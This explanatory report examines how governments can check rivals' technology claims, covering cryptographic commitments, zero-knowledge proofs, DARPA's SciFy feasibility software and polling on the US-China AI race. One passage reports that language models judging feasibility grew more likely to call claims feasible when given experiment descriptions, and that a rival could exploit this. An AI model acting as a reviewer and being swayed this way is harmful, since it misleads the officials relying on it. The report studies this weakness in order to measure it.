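| Challenge set by the doubter | The claimant can solve that problem | How it did so, and at what cost |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An exact statement about the secret method is true | Anything the statement leaves out |
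| Trusted third party | An examiner is convinced | Whether the examiner is right, honest and discreet |

A sealed commitment uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that the two match. On 30 November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had a copy of Anthropic's forthcoming paper and posted a hash of its title. Less than an hour later someone else posted a title that produced the same hash. That person could have learned the title from a leak or guessed it, since titles are short and someone who knows the subject can test many guesses. Adding a long random number to the text before calculating the hash prevents guessing, but a bluffer can still seal 100 conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

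Challenges work well for code-breaking because the answer is easy to check. Mathematicians have used them since 1991, when the RSA Factoring Challenges invited anyone to split large numbers into their two prime factors. In 2020 a French and American team factored a 250-digit number, using computation that would have taken a single computer core about 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit number in about two weeks, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) explains that AI agents helped write the software, but the method was old. Solving a challenge can therefore show good engineering and a large budget rather than a mathematical discovery.

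The doubter can rule this out by choosing a much harder problem. By the standard formula for the old method, factoring a 2,048-bit (617-digit) number takes roughly 100 billion times as much work as factoring the one Lu did. At Lu's prices, it would cost hundreds of times the world's annual output. Anyone who factored a new number of that size would need to have a new method or a powerful quantum computer, or to have stolen the answer. To prevent theft, the doubter should destroy the two primes after multiplying them to make the number.

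Challenges work much less well for hacking. The doubter could set up a fully updated computer and dare the claimant to break in, but the doubter would record the attack and learn the method.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. In March 2026 Google used one to support its claim that it had designed a more efficient way for quantum computers to attack elliptic curve cryptography. Its researchers estimated that early quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof let others verify the resources the attack needs without seeing its design. Symbolic Software (2026) considers this a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

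Google wrote a checking program that ran the secret design on 9,024 random inputs and counted the operations. If the design had given wrong answers for 0.1% of inputs, its chance of passing would have been about 1 in 8,000. The proof showed that the program had run and what result it gave. But it covered only one repeated step of the attack and could not show that anyone will soon build a quantum computer able to run the attack.

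Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits produced a "better" proof without any scientific advance. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how its researchers exploited mistakes in the checking program. Their forged design appeared to need none of a resource-intensive operation that Google's designs used more than two million times, and the program accepted the proof as genuine. Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientists to software and the people who write it. A government would have to be sure that the program contained no mistakes, including deliberate ones. Google was able to fix the mistakes in its program because it had published it.

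Others reproduced and improved on Google's hidden design within about two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

Two teams in a programme run by the Pentagon's DARPA showed that they could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that software had an exploitable flaw without revealing it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure*. Such a proof could help a researcher report a flaw to a software company. It is less useful for threatening an enemy, because it has to specify the software, which the enemy could then search for flaws or stop using. The proof also would not show that the enemy's own copy had the same settings, or that the enemy's defences would miss the intrusion.

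The remaining option is to show the method to someone both sides trust. In late November 2026, 21 leading cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a break. A panel like this could examine the December findings and publish a verdict, which might satisfy banks and allied governments. Beijing would be harder to convince unless it chose some of the examiners, and Washington would be very unlikely to show them the method. Each extra examiner also increases the risk of a leak. If each of 30 people had a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%.

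## Checking whether a technical claim is feasible

In December 2022, 24 Chinese researchers published a paper suggesting that a quantum computer with 372 qubits could break the RSA-2048 cipher. Qubits are the units a quantum computer calculates with, and each can hold a mixture of 0 and 1. Most experts thought breaking the cipher would take millions of them. Machines of the size the paper described were already running, and IBM had announced a 433-qubit chip a month earlier.

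The paper raised fears that China had overtaken the United States in code-breaking, according to Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*. If the method had worked, it would have exposed new messages and years of recorded ones. Security expert Bruce Schneier at first called the paper "not obviously wrong" in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* (2023), but he wondered why the Chinese government had not classified it.

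Some press coverage inflated the claim. Forbes' *Did China Break the Quantum Barrier?* reported that the team claimed to have proved ten qubits and an ordinary computer could decrypt RSA-2048. The team had actually used ten qubits to factor a 48-bit (15-digit) number. The article acknowledged the critics' doubts but urged Washington to speed up its own work on quantum code-breaking.

### Where the code-breaking method failed

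RSA is secure because no one knows a fast way to split a very large number into its two prime factors on an ordinary computer. Many factoring methods collect arithmetical relations and combine them. To factor 1,649, for example, we can divide 41² and 43² by 1,649. The remainders are 32 and 200, and 32 × 200 = 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. This means 114 − 80 = 34 probably shares a factor with 1,649. The shared factor is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

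Factoring a large number requires a great many relations. The Chinese team looked for them with Claus Schnorr's method, which searches a many-dimensional grid for points close to a target. They used an ordinary computer to find a rough answer, then tried to improve it with a quantum procedure called QAOA. The team assumed that a number n bits long requires a grid of about 2n/log₂n dimensions, with one qubit for each. For RSA-2048, that gives 2 × 2,048 / 11 ≈ 372 qubits.

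The claim could hold only if the hardware, the quantum procedure and the assumed grid size were all good enough, and experts found problems with each.

- **Hardware:** Chao-Yang Lu, a Chinese physicist who builds quantum computers, said each qubit would have to work without error 99.9999% of the time, while the best managed about 99.9%, according to Scientific American's *Are Quantum Computers about to Break Online Privacy?*. If the calculation took 1,000 steps on 372 qubits, the chance of an error-free run would be 69% at the higher figure and practically zero at the lower one.
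- **Quantum procedure:** Nobody had shown that QAOA would make factoring faster. The paper admitted this in one sentence near the end. Aaronson, in *Cargo Cult Quantum Factoring*, called it "one of the most actively misleading quantum computing papers" he had seen in 25 years. Guilu Long, one of the Chinese researchers, replied that the paper had stated the limitation, and he promised to move it nearer the front.
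- **Grid size:** Khattar and Yosri (2023), in *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*, replaced the quantum step with an exhaustive search, which does as well as a perfect quantum optimiser could. Their program factored a 70-bit number but failed on every larger one they tried, starting at 80 bits.

The third problem is the most serious because better quantum hardware cannot fix it. *A Practically Scalable Approach to the Closest Vector Problem for Sieving* (2025) explains that usable relations become exponentially rarer as the numbers grow, so anyone using a grid of the assumed size would have to solve exponentially many grid problems.

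No known work has since shown the 372-qubit estimate to be right. Most experts expect a different method, Shor's algorithm, to break RSA eventually. *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers* (Willsch, Hanussek and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024 real quantum computers had used Shor's algorithm to factor no number larger than 35. *Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits* (2026) describes a newer Chinese demonstration that factored six-digit numbers by scanning candidate pairs. Scanning would be infeasible for an RSA-2048 key, which has more than 10³⁰⁰ candidate primes.

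Estimates of how many qubits Shor's algorithm needs have fallen quickly, however. The usual figure in 2023 was 20 million. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts the number at 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048, using qubits made from atoms. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate 22,593 qubits running for just over three days. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops this kind of qubit, and their design needs qubits that avoid one type of error for about 100 years, far longer than anyone has measured. These estimates assume different hardware, so they do not show steady progress toward a working machine. The critics were right about the 2022 method, but their figure of "millions" soon looked too high.

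### How SciFy takes a claim apart

DARPA wants software that can do this kind of checking much faster. Its 2024 call for proposals, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)*, sets out a 32-month programme covering materials science, then AI, then quantum computing. Three of the contracts were worth a total of $12.5 million, according to figures in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three groups seek to automate how to assess enabling technologies*.

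SciFy's question is whether a skilled team with enough resources could achieve the claimed result using present knowledge and technology. The method has three steps:

1. Break the claim into parts that must all be true.
2. Test each part against scientific literature, the laws of physics, calculations or simulations.
3. Judge the whole, asking whether the parts are consistent, whether they would work together, and whether anyone could build the result at a realistic cost and in a realistic time.

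Scientific American gives the example of a rival that claims to have armour made of a self-repairing material. The armour would have to stay solid in both polar cold and jungle heat. If published data or a simulation indicate that the material would be liquid on a tropical summer day, the claim fails, even if the material repairs itself well in a laboratory.

A fuller review would also cover whether the armour stops bullets, how quickly it closes a hole and how much it weighs. Each property might be possible alone but not together with the others, since a material soft enough to flow into a hole may be too soft to stop a bullet. The exact wording of the claim also matters, because the same material might make useful armour for an army that fights only in the Arctic.

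A real test item comes from SFBench, a set of materials claims that Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026), in *SFBench*, developed for the programme. It says that researchers have made alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum that superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin (about −268°C). The expert rated this extremely unlikely, for three connected reasons:

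- Iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at that temperature.
- In ordinary superconductors, electrons travel in pairs, and magnetic fluctuations break the pairs.
- Magnetic elements could make up as much as 80% of the alloy.

The claimed ingredients conflict with the claimed behaviour, so no experiment was necessary. Claims about military AI are seldom so easy to check. DARPA contrasts a claim that steel keeps its strength up to 400°C with the claim that "intelligent mines can discriminate between soldiers and civilians". The steel claim includes a temperature at which to test it, but the mine claim specifies no error rate or conditions. A mine might tell soldiers from civilians in daylight when the soldiers wear uniform, but fail at night or when fighters wear civilian clothes.

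### Scoring the software against experts

SFBench contains 197 claims about batteries, aerospace alloys, superconductors and semiconductors. Experts scored each from −2 (95% confident it is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident it is feasible). They wrote new claims instead of copying published ones, so that an AI model could not just reproduce a memorized answer.

Costello and colleagues measure agreement with weighted kappa. Their version squares the difference between two scores, so a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. It then compares the average with what chance would produce:

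kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose an expert and two AI reviewers score five claims:

| Claim | Expert | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Average squared difference** | | **0.4** | **6.4** |
| **Weighted kappa** | | **0.90** | **−0.60** |

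A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both reviewers match the expert on three claims out of five. Pairing every expert score with every reviewer score gives an average squared difference of 4, which is the figure expected by chance. Reviewer A's mistakes are small, with an average squared difference of 0.4, so its kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. Reviewer B does worse than chance because it rates an impossible claim as certain and a certain claim as impossible.

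The human experts also disagreed at times. When a second expert scored each claim, agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.56. If one expert had leaned towards feasible and the other towards infeasible, the author revised the claim's wording and, where warranted, the score. The second expert then scored it again, and agreement rose to 0.74, but by then the experts had discussed and clarified the claims. A government would usually have to judge a rival's announcement as it stands, so the lower figure may better indicate how much experts would disagree.

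DARPA's targets for agreement between the software and the experts are 0.4 in the materials round, 0.6 in the AI round and 0.8 in the quantum round. The quantum target is higher than the 0.74 that experts reached with each other in SFBench. The comparison is rough because SFBench uses Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, while DARPA uses Fleiss's kappa, which is designed for groups. The subjects also differ, and experts might agree more about quantum computing than about alloys. But once software agrees with experts more than they agree with each other, a higher score may mean only that it has learned their opinions.

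### Results so far

In the first round, DARPA gave each team 48 hours to assess more than 200 materials problems. All the teams reached "moderate" agreement with the experts, which was DARPA's goal, according to Scientific American. In spring 2026 DARPA was still evaluating the AI round, and the quantum round had not begun. No scores from either round appear to be public.

Costello and colleagues also tested three general-purpose OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Each newer model did better, but all three agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The models gave highly consistent answers when they repeated the test, which shows that an AI reviewer can be consistent and still wrong. They worked without web search, and the newest came out in August 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what current AI can do.

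Clayton Kerce, who leads the Georgia Tech team, recalled that experts changed 19% of their assessments after seeing the AI's analysis, but DARPA was still collating the official numbers. If he is right, the software may have found evidence the experts had missed, or the experts may have deferred to a confident, well-referenced argument. To tell which happened, DARPA would need to know whether the revised assessments were more accurate, which may require a laboratory experiment for new materials.

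### How FARSCAPE divides the work

Kerce's system, FARSCAPE, divides a claim among as many as 16 AI agents, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026). The agents work separately and at the same time to search the literature, test parts of the claim against physics and build formal chains of reasoning. A "Main Agent" then compares their findings, rechecks the evidence and resolves contradictions, while a human analyst can challenge or redirect the agents. The system scores the claim from "highly infeasible" to "highly feasible" and lists its reasons, sources and unanswered questions.

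FARSCAPE can repeat an analysis every day, week or month, rerunning only the parts that new research might affect. This would have been useful for RSA, because the estimated number of qubits needed to break it fell so far in three years. FARSCAPE's speed is also useful, since a person working without a break would have less than 15 minutes per problem to finish 200 problems in 48 hours.

However, agreement among 16 agents is weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent experts. Agents that run on the same AI model may share its blind spots, and if several find the same paper with an error in it, they may all repeat the error.

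### What partial evidence does to an AI reviewer

*Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026), co-written by a member of another SciFy team, studies how language models make these judgments. It asked five models whether each of 615 claims from *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), an earlier materials benchmark, was feasible. Some prompts contained only the claim, while others also included descriptions of relevant experiments or their results. The table shows how often the models were right.

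| Model | Claim only | With half the experiment descriptions | With all the experiment descriptions | With all the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 64% |

Descriptions of experiments made four of the five models less accurate, especially when incomplete. Mohammadi and colleagues rightly conclude that experimental results are more reliable evidence than descriptions, but the results helped very little, and two models did slightly worse with them.

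A second set of claims suggests why the experiment descriptions did harm. Published research supported every claim in that set, so "feasible" was always the right answer. GPT-4o gave that answer 79% of the time when it saw only the claim, and 98% of the time when it also saw the descriptions. The models may have become more likely to call a claim feasible simply because it came with a description of an experiment. A rival could exploit this by publishing details of its equipment and leaving out the results. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

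### Feasible lies and unlikely truths

A result can be feasible even if the rival has not achieved it. A feasibility review would not have exposed North Korea's misleading Hwasong-17 film, because the missile was feasible and later flew.

A careful liar can choose a false claim that will pass a feasibility review. In the earlier example with Bayes's rule, 36 rivals displayed a weapon and only 12 had it. If a review rules out six of the 24 bluffs as physically impossible, 12 of the remaining 30 displays are real, so the chance that any one of them is real rises from 33% to 40%. If every bluffer claims something feasible, the chance stays at 33%. Feasibility reviews are therefore most useful against people who are careless, ignorant or sincerely mistaken.

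Reviewers can also reject a true claim because the advance behind it is secret. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods when they announced weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026, so software that searched published papers would not have found those methods. A rival could also publish false papers to make a real weapon look impossible or an imaginary one look feasible. DARPA warns that AI can now produce convincing but inaccurate scientific text quickly and in large amounts.

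Real breakthroughs may look wrong even when the researchers publish everything. The reasoning against the superconducting alloy is sound for ordinary superconductors. But in 2008 Japanese researchers reported an iron compound that superconducts at 26 kelvin, which surprised physicists for much the same reason. A reviewer that had learned only the older rule might have dismissed it.

SFBench is not a good test of whether software would miss a real breakthrough. SFBench reports that difficult feasible claims were much harder to invent than difficult infeasible ones. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or so uncertain that experts could not agree without an experiment.

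Real breakthroughs are also rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 startling claims are true, and that a reviewer is right 90% of the time about both true and false ones. The reviewer would pass nine true claims and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of the claims that passed would be true. The reviewer would also reject one real breakthrough. Schneier wrote of new code-breaking techniques that betting against them is usually smart, but "someday, that bet will be wrong". A claim that does poorly in review can therefore still deserve a closer look if the stakes are high, as when a rival says it can read secret messages.

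### Expert panels, proofs and replication

Expert panels can ask questions that aren't answered in any paper. In DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, government and laboratory scientists examine quantum computing companies' plans and act as devil's advocates. DARPA gave 15 companies contracts for a six-month first stage in April 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. By that November, 11 had advanced to the second stage, according to Semafor's *DARPA new quantum program a game-changer for the tech* (2025). Joe Altepeter, who runs the initiative, had told Breaking Defense in February that he was pleasantly surprised by how well companies were doing, but worried that his team had not eliminated more.

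The companies cooperate because they want DARPA's money and approval. A Chinese weapons laboratory would not cooperate, so a panel judging its claims would have to rely on published work and intelligence reports. Panels can still judge claims quickly when the method is public. Within days of Anthropic's November 2026 paper on quantum attacks against newer ciphers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group judged such threats largely hypothetical for now, according to CBS News. But good specialists are scarce, and the SFBench experts struggled to judge claims even slightly outside their own specialities. Software that can search many fields may help most with such claims.

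Computer-checked proofs can settle some mathematical parts of a claim. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents helped produce a formal proof that Shor's algorithm can factor RSA-2048 keys. The proof does not establish whether anyone can build a quantum computer reliable enough to run the algorithm.

Replication is the strongest check when a claimant publishes enough detail. Khattar and Yosri needed only ordinary computers to show that the 2022 method failed, and they published their code so that others could repeat the test. But their paper appeared about seven months after the original, whereas Aaronson rejected the claim within two weeks. Replicating a new alloy or weapon usually takes longer and costs more.

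Governments can seldom copy a rival's secret weapon, but they can try to build something that does the same job. If their engineers succeed, the weapon is feasible, but the rival may still not have it. If they fail, the rival may be bluffing or may have found a method the engineers missed.

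## Evidence on misperception, racing and wasted spending

Experts can judge whether a rival's claim is possible, but a government's spending depends on what its officials, advisers and voters believe the rival already has. Researchers have measured some of these beliefs, mainly among Chinese military writers and the American public. They know much less about what the officials who decide on spending believe.

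### What Chinese military experts believed

For *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), CSET analysed 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. It chose these writers because they were closer to the daily work of developing AI than the leaders whose speeches and plans foreign analysts usually study.

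The Chinese experts tended to believe the US military had more AI than public reporting supported. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and deployments, and CSET compared their fears to the Cold War missile gap. The experts worried about an American anti-ship missile with AI guidance, software that finds and exploits flaws in networks, and anything that would leave China less time to respond to an attack.

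The articles also frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason for China to invest faster, as the spiral model would predict. But engineers who want research money have a reason to describe the rival as far ahead, so the articles may have been written partly to win funding. CSET also compared the articles with public reports, so a writer who correctly guessed at a secret American system would have counted as overestimating.

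The same experts described serious problems at home, including shortages of data, technically trained personnel and advanced chips. People know the faults of their own programmes in detail but see mostly the successes a rival advertises. This could lead both sides to overestimate each other even if neither tried to deceive.

The articles predate ChatGPT and the AI-guided drones used in Ukraine. A later CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examines what holds the PLA back, but no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with American capabilities. It is therefore unclear whether Chinese experts still overestimate them.

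### What Americans believe about China

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 American adults. Asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% named China, 12% named the United States, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. The United States leads by several months on tests of public models, but the question was broad, and some people may have been thinking of robots or factories. Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China, at 36%.

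This belief is older than DeepSeek's success. In a 2018 survey described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52% of Americans rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% said the same of U.S. research. Each person rated only one country, so nobody compared the two directly.

Better information about AI might not change such views much. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 38% of 2,000 people surveyed rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at ten out of ten. People who said they were more familiar with AI were neither more nor less worried. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of China rather than fears about AI. But people who know ChatGPT well may still know nothing about Chinese models, so the survey does not show how they would react to accurate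 figures on those models.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, examined the same mismatch in Washington in an article for ChinaTalk. Qian argues that Americans make three mistakes about Chinese AI:

- **They treat ambitions as achievements.** A government plan to lead the world becomes evidence that China is about to.
- **They treat resources as capabilities.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing.
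- **They treat examples as the whole picture.** A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Some of Qian's rebuttals are weak. Qian notes that China has less electricity per person, but a data centre needs spare power on the grid, whatever the population. The sample of 100 researchers leaves out everyone who never left China. Qian attributes the fear of losing to anxiety that makes people seize on selective evidence, but the article's support for this is conversations and examples, not a measurement of what officials believe.

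Qian is more convincing in arguing that Washington has no target for the size of its lead. People there said they would be more comfortable with slower AI development if the United States were further ahead, but none could say how far ahead was enough. The size of the lead matters because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. By that rule, a government that believes it is seven months ahead could spend up to seven months on extra safety work, while one that believes it is level could spend none. Overestimating China could therefore lead the United States to give up time for safety work as well as waste money.

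### What happens when people hear about a rival's weapons

To find out whether such beliefs affect policy preferences, researchers have to vary what they tell people. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first. Strong support roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), which reports a sample of 3,128 adults. Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions, so they could see what had changed and may have felt they should respond to it.

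*AI on the Battlefield?* avoids that problem by describing a randomised experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers attribute this to security concerns, but an ally's weapon poses little threat, so the news may also have made the weapons seem more normal. Competition from other countries did not change support for international limits. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier found that moral objections faded when people heard that adversaries were building such weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

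GovAI tested arguments about the race itself. Everyone in its 2018 experiment read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read one of three messages:

| Message | Effect on support for more military AI |
|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | Little |
| The race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk | Agreement fell by 27% |
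| The race could cause a catastrophic war, with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to humanity's common good | Little |

Two of the messages warned of war, but only one changed people's views, so the result may depend on the messenger or the wording. The appeal to stay ahead may have had little effect because everyone had just read about a race. GovAI recommended that researchers test the effect of giving people accurate information about both countries' capabilities, but no published study appears to have done so.

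In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play companies racing in pairs for a prize. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A player who won or tied could lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

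The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The rival's last move had a larger effect. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high (e^0.607) if the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing unsafe development (e^−0.296 ≈ 0.74). This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen unsafe development, a lead was no longer associated with more caution. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions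 had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. The players also saw their true positions throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of false beliefs about position.

War games involve more realistic decisions but give researchers less control. In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games. Teams very often stole AI models or the algorithms behind them. Deception was common even after teams agreed to slow down, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. But the game starts close to a race, and the facilitators did not compare teams that had accurate information with teams that had exaggerated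 information.

Direct evidence on misperception and military AI is therefore limited. None of these studies tested whether a false estimate of a rival's AI still affects people's spending choices after they learn the correct one. Such an experiment would need to give serving officials, or people with similar experience, a false estimate, ask them to set a budget, then correct the estimate and ask them again. It would also need a second group that had the accurate estimate from the start. If the misled group still wanted to spend more than the second group after the correction, that would suggest exaggerated claims could keep raising spending even after analysts expose them.

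CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 most Americans said the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also favoured slowing AI development. Answers depend partly on how pollsters describe the choice. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll that found people split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the danger.

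According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but President Trump has resisted a slowdown, citing China. Public fear of China therefore cannot explain American policy by itself.

### Three alarms and what followed

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department said the Chinese military had used supercomputers to help design weapons, including nuclear ones. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, traces the decision to the 1990s, when American policy was to allow exports for civilian use and refuse those that would significantly help the Chinese military. As China brought its companies and armed forces closer together, American officials found it harder to tell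 civilian buyers from military ones, and they eventually restricted advanced chips for the whole country.

Some evidence supported the alarm in this case, and China's own policy had made its intentions harder to read. Kot warns that the argument rests on a single case. The military explanation may also be incomplete. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the controls were also partly a response to concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Some people believed that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance.

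**The "Manhattan Project" proposal, 2024.** On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission asked Congress to allow multiyear contracts and wanted the Pentagon to give the work a "DX" rating, which secures top priority for funding and resources. The commission called the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

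One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found no evidence for this in the commission's 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending the American programme. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces.

China's public plans do not settle whether it has a programme to build AGI. Its main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and its 2026 five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards it, according to Transformer. But a secret programme would not appear in either document, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Still, the commission needed positive evidence of a Chinese programme to justify proposing a wartime effort, and it published none.

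Two commissioners were still promoting the idea in Axios (2025) the following February. Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department project to apply AI to science, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Its stated purpose is to speed up research rather than to build AGI before China does.

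On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tests. Many people concluded that China had caught up for about $5.6 million, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek had given the $5.6 million figure for the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Readers who compared it with an American company's whole budget had exaggerated the claim themselves.

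The dates also show that DeepSeek did not cause everything that people linked to it. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on the day R1 came out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to do so. The day after the release, before the market panic, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. DeepSeek may have had more influence on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for fewer rules, faster construction and more government purchases of AI, but technology companies had used China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018.

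People also used the threat from China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls. Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided". The threat alone cannot explain which policy a government chose, so an analyst also has to look at who stood to gain.

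Several people who warned of a race had a financial interest in government spending on AI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of government money. One official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Commercial motives like these are a reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make the warnings false. The publication Transformer lists CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, and Transformer's own main funder also supported both.

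### Is there an AI arms race?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivalry makes the military spending of two or more comparable countries grow abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth is 4–5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%.

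Scharre concludes that military AI fails this test. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total. Private companies invest far more, but mostly not in weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the Pentagon's share at about 1%, also based on earlier Bloomberg work. He said that if AI were really the Pentagon's first priority, as its leaders claimed, the budget would show it.

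A small share can still grow very fast. The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is growth of 31% a year before adjusting for inflation, well above Wallace's threshold, although Wallace applied it to all military spending. The $800 million request is also less than a sixth of Bloomberg's figure for the year before, which shows how much spending figures depend on what people count as AI.

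Newer budgets are larger but no easier to compare. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.4% of the total. That figure includes entire drones and boats as well as their software, so it cannot be used to measure how much AI spending has grown since 2020.

Total military spending is now closer to Wallace's 10% threshold. The White House described its 2026 defence request as a 13% increase, and in January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50% more. China's official budget grew by 7.2% in 2025, though its true spending is uncertain. Even if both countries passed the threshold, Wallace's definition also requires that their rivalry cause the growth. Much of the American money is for ships, missile defence and other projects with their own supporters at home.

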